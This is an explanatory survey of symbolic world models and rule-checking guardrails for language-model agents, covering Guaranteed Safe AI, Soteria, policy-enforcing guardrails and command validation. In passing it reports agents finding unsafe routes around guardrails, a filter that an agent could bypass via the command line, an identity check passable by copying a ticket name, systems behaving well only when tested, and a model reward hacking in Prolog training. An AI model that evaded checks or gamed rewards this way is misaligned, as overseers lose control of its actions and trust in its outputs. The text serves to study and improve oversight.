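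### Inferring rules from play

Writing a program from stated rules is a form of translation, since the text already contains the rules. Inferring the rules from recorded games is harder and sometimes impossible. If no recorded game reaches the 100-move limit with unequal pieces, programs with and without the extra rule fit the recordings equally well, and any learner would need some other source of knowledge to tell them apart.

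Aguilar Martín found that GPT-5.4 and its smaller version failed to write the rule even when the recordings contained examples of it. With 54 real examples, both got about 96% of the transitions right, but neither wrote the rule. Another 120 runs, with up to 200 games in the first batch, also failed to produce it. The error messages in those runs had left out the correct answers, which might have explained the failures, so Aguilar Martín added the answers and ran 12 more attempts. All 12 failed, and in nine of them the model repaired everything except the missing rule. The smaller model wrote the rule correctly the first time when it was given the rule in words.

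Language models can infer rules. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of games that come without instructions, so a player has to work out both the rules and the goal. In *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (2026), an agent writes a Python model of each game as it plays, checks it against everything it has observed, and plans with it. The agent fully solved 8 of the 25 public games with GPT-5.4 and 15 with GPT-5.5. By October 2026, according to *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (Liu, Warrier and colleagues, 2026), the best agent systems were scoring at or near the maximum on these games. Unlike the models in the chess experiment, these agents can try an action to see what it does, and they aren't given an incomplete set of written rules that could mislead them.

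Winning doesn't require a correct model. Liu, Warrier and colleagues searched the records of successful AI runs for mistaken conclusions about the rules and found 593. The agents later corrected 451 of them, but the records show no correction for the other 142, nearly a quarter. An auditor who reused such a model for a different purpose would inherit its errors.

Atari games are harder in another way, because enemies move unpredictably and the screen doesn't show everything that matters. In *Mind-Studio*, Dong, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had a language model write a program from selected recordings, plus a file describing the game's objects, controls and layout. Their headline result is for the maze game *Montezuma's Revenge*. For the actions the planner chose, the program predicted the player's exact position several frames later 48.7% of the time, compared with 0.3% for PoE-World, an earlier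 method that combines many small programs.

The scores were less impressive on random play that had not gone into writing the programs:

| Game | Mind-Studio | PoE-World | Language model predicting directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assault | 98% | 33% | 0% |
| Skiing | 69% | 66% | 31% |
| Alien | 16% | 23% | 16% |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 16% | 5% | 12% |

These scores cover only the player's position. Better prediction also didn't reliably lead to better play. In the run that produced the 48.7%, all three methods reached the same five of eight subgoals. Across 56 comparisons, the more accurate method did better in 16, tied in 28 and did worse in 12. One reason, according to Dong and colleagues, is that their programs always predict a single outcome, so a move that looks safe in the preview can still run into an enemy that moves at random.

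### Code or PDDL for an auditor

Code can express things that basic PDDL can't. The thirty-day limit on backups takes one line:

```
def delete(state, f):
    if f in state.files and f in state.backup_day:
        if state.today - state.backup_day[f] < 30:
            state.files.remove(f)
    return state
```

An auditor can also run this program forward. If the agent deletes the notes when their backup is 29 days old, the program allows the deletion, but when the auditor advances the date by one day, no usable copy is left. The PDDL version of delete(f) has no dates, so nobody could find this problem by examining it.

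PDDL is easier to analyse exhaustively than program code. An action schema lists everything the action requires and everything it changes, so a few sentences were enough to prove that the file agent's original model never loses a file. In a Python program, any function might alter the list of files, and a condition may depend on other functions that the auditor also has to read. Li and colleagues likewise say that PDDL-style predicates make preconditions and effects easier to track and verify.

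A basic PDDL model with a fixed set of objects also has a finite number of states, so a search can in principle visit them all. The delete function above has infinitely many states because its dates have no upper limit, and no method can determine for every possible program which states it can reach. Versions of PDDL with numbers have the same difficulty. An auditor could make the states finite again by replacing the dates with ages from 0 to 30 days, but would then have to show that this simplification doesn't hide any problems.

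A program that models a small enough game can be checked in every reachable state. Aguilar Martín compared a tic-tac-toe program with the true rules in all 5,478 reachable states and found no error that could affect play. But even Trike, another small board game in the study, has more than three million states. The check also required a correct program to compare against.

The two notations can be combined. Li and colleagues describe TheoryCoder, which plans with PDDL operators at a high level and uses Python functions written by a language model for the details. An auditor could search the PDDL part exhaustively for plans that lose a file. The auditor would still need to test whether the Python functions do what the PDDL operators specify, and those tests could miss a rule as rare as the one about large files.

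## Checking AI agents' actions against symbolic models

A program can now check a language-model agent's planned actions against written rules before the agent carries them out. In two 2026 studies, agents with such checks broke none of the rules and usually completed more tasks than agents without them. People wrote or corrected most of the rules, which mainly covered jobs with a fixed set of tools, such as airline customer service. But the best-known proposal for such checks was meant for much more capable and general AI systems.

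### A proof relative to a model

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, argue that testing can't justify high confidence in a powerful AI system. Testers may miss serious failures, and a system might behave well only when it detects that it is in a test. They propose three components instead:

- **World model:** a mathematical description of how the system's outputs affect the world.
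- **Safety specification:** a mathematical description of which effects are acceptable.
- **Verifier:** a program that proves the system meets the specification according to the world model, or puts an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't.

For the file agent, the two schemas are the world model, and "no file is ever lost" is the specification. The proof is the short argument that no step can break that property. A small program can check the proof, so people don't have to follow it or understand how the AI chooses the actions it proposes.

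Dalrymple and colleagues want the world model to be interpretable because people have to trust it. They rank kinds of world model by how much safety each would provide. A neural network that simulates the world comes near the bottom. Causal models that human experts have fully audited rank higher, followed by models proved to be sound simplifications of the laws of physics, which rank higher still. They also suggest that a readable model of the world may be easier to build than a readable account of how a capable agent chooses its actions. The rules of chess, for example, are much simpler than a strategy for playing it well.

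### Can anyone model an open world?

In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds objects that the proposal only moves the problem, because someone still has to show that the world model matches the world. Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* adds that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like complete symbolic rules. A commenter on Dickson's post points out that the difficulty arises even between computer programs. A developer might prove that a program behaves as intended, but could not prove that its ordinary requests will never trigger an unknown bug in someone else's database server, because that would require a model of every system the program might affect.

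Dalrymple and colleagues reply that the model need not be complete. How much detail it needs depends on the specification and on where people use the system. If the specification covers only backups, the file agent's model can omit the files' contents. If the specification also forbids destroying evidence, the model must include legal holds. This is a good answer for harms that somebody has thought to specify, but it doesn't help anyone find other harms.

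The model can also be imprecise without being wrong. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (Ammann, 2025), by a co-author of the proposal, gives the example of a model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50. Such a model is a "sound overapproximation", meaning that it allows for everything that could happen and perhaps some things that couldn't.

Nobody can predict when a colleague will edit the notes on the shared drive, but a model can allow for an edit between any two steps. Backing up the notes and then deleting them is then unsafe, because a colleague might edit them in between and the deletion would lose that edit. If the drive has a command that locks a file, the agent can make the plan safe by locking the notes before backing them up. Without such a command, no deletion is safe under the model, which is sound but too strict to be useful.

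Critics doubt that useful models of this kind are feasible outside narrow settings. In a comment on Ammann's post, Hatfield-Dodds calls the claim "risible", and another commenter asks how anyone would build one for human psychology. A model that allowed for every way a person might react would rule out almost any conversation. Hatfield-Dodds also argues that monitoring a system for surprises would be pointless if its guarantee were real. This objection is weaker because the guarantee holds only if the world model is right, and monitoring can reveal when the model is wrong.

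Dalrymple and colleagues would also take errors in the model into account. If the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step, a plan of *n* steps that is safe in the model is safe in reality with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

With an ε of 0.1%, this gives 90% for 100 steps but only 37% for 1,000. The calculation also needs a reliable estimate of ε, which is hard to get when a rule that rarely matters in the records often matters to a planner.

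Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that an AI able to carry out complicated, dangerous plans reliably would show that sufficiently accurate world models are possible. But such a model might exist only inside a neural network, where nobody could read it. They accept that accuracy and interpretability may conflict when a model has to include human behaviour.

Steve Omohundro, another co-author, defends a narrower use in a comment on the same post. A DNA synthesis machine could accept only sequences on a safety board's approved list. The machine would then need no model of biology, though the board would still have to judge each sequence. SAM's learned models are similarly cautious, since they permit only actions that the evidence shows will work.

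### Soteria: a contract for every tool

*SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that checks both the plans and the individual actions of language-model agents. These agents act by calling tools, functions that can, for example, look up, cancel or refund an airline reservation.

Each tool has a contract. Its precondition restricts the inputs, so that a payment must be positive, for example. Its postcondition describes the output, such as a confirmation number. Further rules govern the order of calls. One of them requires the agent to check that no flight in a reservation has already been flown before cancelling it:

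∀*c*: Cancel. ∃*c′*: No-Flown. *c′* ≺ *c* ∧ *c′*.reservation = *c*.reservation ∧ *c′*.result = true

The agent may cancel a reservation only after a check on that reservation has returned "true". Another rule requires the refund amount to come from a reservation the agent has looked up, so that the agent can't invent a figure.

The system works as follows:

1. A language model drafts the contracts and rules from the company's policy and the tools' documentation. People correct the draft and compare it with the policy clause by clause.
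2. For each request, a language model writes a plan in the form of a flowchart with branches. It can reuse smaller plans that have already passed the checks.
3. Dafny, an automatic program verifier, checks that every call meets its precondition, that the plan can't get stuck, and that every path through it obeys the rules.
4. If a check fails, the language model receives the reason and tries again, up to eight times.
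5. As the agent works, a monitor checks each call before it runs and blocks any that would break a rule.

Suppose a plan looks up a reservation and cancels it if the customer booked within the last 24 hours. Dafny keeps a log of the calls on each path. The path that ends in a cancellation has no check for flown flights, so Soteria rejects the plan before any tool runs. Testing the plan on a reservation with no flown flights would not have exposed the mistake.

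A contract resembles an action schema, but it covers only a call's inputs and outputs, and the rules cover only the record of calls. Soteria therefore has no model of the airline's database. It can establish that the agent checked before cancelling, but not that the result of the check is still true. A similar rule for the shared drive would require the agent to check for a backup before each deletion. Unless the rule set a time limit, a check from last month would satisfy it even if the backup had since expired.

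### What Soteria achieved

He and colleagues tested Soteria with four language models on 207 tasks. A task counted as a success only if the agent completed it without breaking a rule. The table gives the results for the strongest model, Claude Opus 4.6. The last set of tasks involves files, documents and a command line.

| Tasks | Completed with no guardrail | Successes with no guardrail | Successes with the best rival guardrail | Successes with Soteria |
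|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline (50) | 64.0% | 52.0% | 56.0% | 88.0% |
| Retail (114) | 53.5% | 46.5% | 38.6% | 90.4% |
| Files and command line (43) | 30.2% | 11.6% | 9.3% | 18.6% |

Soteria's agents broke no rules with any of the models because its monitor blocks every call that would break one. The result therefore can't show whether any rules are missing or wrong. He et al. corrected some rules and added others while auditing the results.

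The success rates, which are more informative, rose for every model on every set of tasks, though Soteria with Opus 4.6 completed fewer of the file tasks than the unguarded agent did. Whether completing fewer is a real loss depends on the rules. One rule requires the agent to read each file back after writing it, but an agent that skips this step may still have written the file correctly.

The team also added Soteria's parts one at a time on the airline tasks:

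| Version | Success, GPT-5.4-mini | Success, Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Plan without checks | 44% | 32% |
| Plus verification of the plan | 46% | 32% |
| Plus reusable smaller plans | 50% | 38% |
| Plus the monitor | 60% | 62% |

Verifying the plan in advance did little on its own, and the monitor brought the largest gain. A blocked agent can consult its verified plan to find another way forward, so the plan may have contributed to that gain. The experiment can't show how much, because it had no condition with the monitor but no plan.

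These checks also cost money. Soteria writes a new plan at each turn of a conversation, which raised the average cost of an airline task with Opus 4.6 from $0.32 to $0.80. On the file tasks, which need only one plan, Soteria cut the cost by more than half.

### Most written rules need only simple checks

In *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, Hong, She and colleagues (2026) examined which rules a program can enforce. They reviewed 80 tests of agents' safety and security and found that only seven included rules precise enough to verify. None of the 55 tests for general-purpose agents clearly stated such rules for the agent as a whole.

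They then went through three policies sentence by sentence, for an airline agent, a car's voice assistant and an agent that handles medical records. Ordinary code could enforce 93 of the 126 requirements (74%). That was 42 of 51 for the airline agent, 17 of 18 for the car assistant and 34 of 57 for the medical agent. All but five of the 93 needed only simple checks, such as confirming that a ticket belongs to the customer before cancelling it. These figures are a rough guide to what companies would need, because the airline and car policies come from research benchmarks and language models generated the medical one.

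The other requirements told the agent to keep a certain tone (such as remaining neutral), avoid making up information, conduct a conversation in a set order, or use common sense. The airline agent, for instance, must not offer compensation unless the customer explicitly asks for it, and a program can't reliably tell what counts as asking. A company could instead block compensation until the customer replies with only the word "compensation". That rule is easy to enforce, but many customers with a good claim would never type that word.

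A check inside the tool avoids the problem of outdated answers in Soteria's airline rule, because a cancellation function that looks up the flight itself uses the current record. The drive could likewise check for a backup as part of every deletion. However, some of Hong and colleagues' checks rely on information from the agent. Their cancellation function compares the customer identity that the agent provides with the name on the ticket. An agent could pass this check by copying the name from the ticket, unless another check ties the identity to the customer's login.

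The researchers then ran the agents with and without these guardrails:

| Agent | Tasks with a violation, no guardrails | Tasks completed, no guardrails | Tasks completed, with guardrails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline, GPT-4o | 52% | 36% | 48% |
| Airline, GPT-5 | 20% | 68% | 70% |
| Car assistant, GPT-5 | 21% | 59% | 72% |
| Medical records, GPT-5 | 23% | 59% | 67% |

When simulated users tried to trick the unguarded medical agent, it broke a rule in 62% of tasks. The guardrails prevented all such violations by design, and they don't seem to have made the agents less useful. The improvements for the airline agents could be due to chance, but those for the car and medical agents were statistically significant. Hong and colleagues think the error messages helped, because an agent that learns why its call failed can try something else.

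A study covered in *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a survey by Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), reported much lower task success. Its guardrail blocked 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents still finished under 5% of their tasks correctly and without a violation, because they found other unsafe routes. Soteria and the guardrail from Hong and colleagues blocked every violation of the rules they were scored on, so their agents could finish only by routes that obeyed those rules, which may explain part of the difference. Dantas and colleagues rate the certainty of the evidence as very low for seven of the nine main claims in their survey.

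### Checking a command before it runs

General-purpose agents often work through a command line, where no company policy lists everything they may do. *Look Before You Leap* (Althoubi, 2026) tests whether simple checks can catch faulty commands before they run. A program checks that the command is grammatical, that the tool exists, and that the tool accepts the options given. It extracts the lists of options from the tools' help text.

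The checks caught 95.8% of invalid commands but rejected 10% of valid ones, always because a real option was missing from those obtained from the help text. Ignoring the most ambiguous kind of option reduced false alarms to 7% and let no more errors through. The checks on grammar and on the tool's existence raised no false alarms. They caught half of the errors because the test was designed so that half of the invalid commands had one of those two faults.

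Althoubi also studied edits to program files. An agent may decide to replace lines 40 to 52, but if someone has since added a line at the top, the edit overwrites the wrong lines and still reports success. When the lines had shifted by one, edits by line number corrupted 99.1% of files. Edits that quoted the exact text to be replaced failed harmlessly if the text wasn't there. Quoting the text makes the agent's assumption about the file explicit, so a program can check it before making the edit.

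These checks don't test whether the action is a good idea. A command to delete the notes would pass even if the notes had no backup, because the command is grammatical, the tool exists and the options are real. Althoubi also assumes that the agent makes honest mistakes and isn't trying to get around the checks.

### Does the agent act on the model?

A symbolic model can generate an agent's plan, filter the agent's actions or merely describe the agent. The table lists some examples, with the source of each model:

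| Example | Role of the model | Where the model came from |
|---|---|---|
| Remote Agent | generates the plan | written by hand |
| PDDLCoder | generates the plan | written by a language model |
| Soteria | filters plans and actions | drafted by a language model, corrected by people |
| Hong and colleagues' guardrails | filter actions | written by hand as code |
| Althoubi's option lists | filter actions | extracted from help text |
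| Verma and colleagues' capability models | describe the agent | learned by questioning the agent |

When a planner generates the plan, every action in it comes from the model, so an overseer can find the precondition or goal that each step serves. The software that carries out the plan can still fail, as the executive's deadlock showed.

A filter lets the agent choose its own actions and uses the symbolic model only to decide which ones go through. The overseer doesn't need to know whether the agent uses the model, but the filter must check every route to a dangerous action. If it checks a file-deletion function but not the command line, the agent can still delete files through the command line.

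A description learned by questioning the agent can help people decide which tasks to give the agent or which actions need a filter, but it does not block any actions on its own.

In Soteria's strict mode, an agent may take only the next step in its plan. In guided mode, it may make any call that breaks no rule. If a customer asks the agent to cancel one reservation and look up another, but the plan covers only the cancellation, strict mode blocks the lookup and guided mode allows it. The results above come from the version with the monitor, which uses guided mode. An overseer who reads that version's plan therefore knows what the agent may not do, but can't be sure which of the permitted actions it will take.

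Making an agent write a program doesn't guarantee that the program contains its reasoning. In *Training Language Models to Use Prolog as a Tool*, Mellgren, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2025) trained a small language model to solve school maths problems with Prolog, a language of facts and logical rules, and wanted the programs to show the reasoning. The most accurate version got 89.87% of the answers right, but only 1.60% of its programs passed a basic test of structure. This version worked the problems out in ordinary language and used Prolog for the last calculation.

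Suppose a shop has 12 boxes of six pens and sells ten pens. An auditable program would state the number of boxes, the pens in each and the pens sold, then derive the number left. The trained model might multiply 12 by six in prose and give Prolog only 72 − 10. The program would be correct, but a reader couldn't tell from it where the 72 came from.

Mellgren and colleagues call this reward hacking, because the training rewarded right answers and the model learned to produce them without reasoning in Prolog. They conclude that rewarding structure makes programs easier to audit but less accurate. Their own results suggest that the loss of accuracy can be small. With a prompt that told the model to review its reasoning, adding rewards for structure and for similarity to reference programs raised the share of well-structured programs from 1.33% to 91.47%. When the model could make several attempts,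 accuracy fell only from 88.53% to 87.73%. However, a program passes the structure test if it defines one extra predicate and contains one arithmetic constraint, so some of the reasoning could still be missing from it.

An agent's written plan can likewise be poor evidence of its reasons, though a filter would still catch any step that broke a rule.

None of the filters in the table learned its rules from traces of behaviour. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) proposes agents that learn a world model and verify it as they go, but it is a research agenda rather than a working system. In one of its examples, a delivery robot has often used the main corridor of a warehouse but seldom a shortcut. Its learned model predicts that the shortcut is safe because the robot has never encountered the forklift trucks that use it. The verifier should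 mark such a route as uncertified until the robot has more data. This would help with unfamiliar places, but a hazard that the robot's sensors can't detect could still be missing from the model after many trips.

### How much a reviewer has to read

Althoubi points out that a person can't audit every action of a fast agent. With a filter, people review the rules once and a program checks each action against them. Soteria's rule sets have 24 formulas for the airline, 33 for the shop and 41 for the file tasks, and each set took a few hours to prepare. R1, by comparison, had reached 6,200 rules by 1987.

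But someone who understands both the notation and the policy needs to read each formula carefully. Language models don't yet translate policies reliably enough to make this check unnecessary. Dantas and colleagues report that on one benchmark, only 24.8% to 34.2% of language models' translations from English into PDDL had the right meaning. An airline manager could review an English version of each formula instead, as the Remote Agent's engineers did, but would not notice if the English and the logic differed.

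Language models can also produce far more rules than anyone will read. To find requirements for the medical agent, Hong and colleagues used an automated hazard analysis, which works backwards from possible harms, and it produced 5,138 candidates. At two minutes each, reading them would take a person more than four working weeks. They took a random 4% and condensed them. That was reasonable for an experiment, but a hospital that did the same could discard a rule it needed.

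False alarms take time too. If an agent runs 500 valid commands a day, a warning on 7% of them means 35 false alarms. Althoubi's design sends the warnings to the agent, which can respond to them. A person who received them all would probably soon stop reading them closely.

None of these studies examined how a set of rules held up when the company's policy or tools changed. Soteria would detect some changes, because it stops if a tool's output breaks its contract. If the cancellation function began to return "pending" instead of "cancelled", Soteria would stop at the next cancellation. But if the backup service shortened its limit from thirty days to fourteen, every call would return the same output as before, and Soteria would not detect the change. Someone would have to read the provider's notice and change the rule.

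Althoubi's option lists are easier to maintain. After a software update, a program can extract them again from the new help text, usually within a few seconds per tool. This works because the developers have already documented the options in a machine-readable form.
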